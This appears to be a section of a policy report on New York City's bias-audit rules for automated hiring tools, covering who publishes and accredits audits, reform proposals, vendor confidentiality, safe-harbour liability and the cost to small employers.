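| Who publishes? | The employer, on its own website | The regulator, in a public register | Employers face more lawsuits |
| Who accredits the auditor? | Nobody | An independent body with standard training and exams | Large firms may shape the rules to suit themselves |

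Changing who publishes audits would probably achieve the most for the least effort. If auditors had to send every completed report to DCWP, employers could no longer keep an audit private because they disliked the result. DCWP could also spot opinion shopping more easily, because it would see which auditors never report a problem. Having an agency select the auditors would address the conflict of interest more directly, but the agency would need enough expertise, and DCWP has struggled to review 32 reports.

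### Proposals for reform and companies' concerns

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. Several would cost little, such as a public register, a standard format that computers can read, and a ban on overwriting old reports. They also want auditors to cover more groups, explain how they pooled data, calculate the effect of missing information, and have greater access to the tools. Employers would also have to register an audit before using a covered tool. This would help with null compliance only if the law also defined covered tools more clearly, because otherwise an employer could still decide that its tool didn't count.

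Groves and colleagues also call for clearer definitions and metrics and more accountability. They say industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

Companies reasonably object to some of this, because a full report could reveal how a product works or help applicants game it. Lam and colleagues would therefore publish the criteria, the result on each one and the auditor's opinion, but not all the evidence. To protect a vendor's model during the audit, Gerchick and colleagues suggest giving the auditor an interface for running any test without seeing the model's internal parameters.

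Legal risk is harder to remove. An employer that publishes a poor ratio may be worse off than one that publishes nothing. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered a *safe harbour*, which would protect employers from liability if they report as the city requires. A safe harbour would encourage honest reports, but a broad one would take evidence away from people who had suffered discrimination. A narrower one could protect an employer for a limited time while it fixed the problem, and leave applicants' own claims intact. In the meantime, DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which helps employers find mistakes but can also keep those mistakes confidential.

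Audits burden small companies most. AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 person-hours, which a firm with 30 employees could not spare. Calculating impact ratios takes far less work, and pooling data reduces the work further but hides what happens at each employer. As a compromise, the vendor could pay for one thorough audit of the tool, and each employer could add its own selection rates at the cutoff it actually uses. A small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable ratio in one year, but it could report the counts and let the regulator combine several years. New York can't easily impose this on vendors outside the city, but employers could ask for it in their contracts, and a state or national law could require it.
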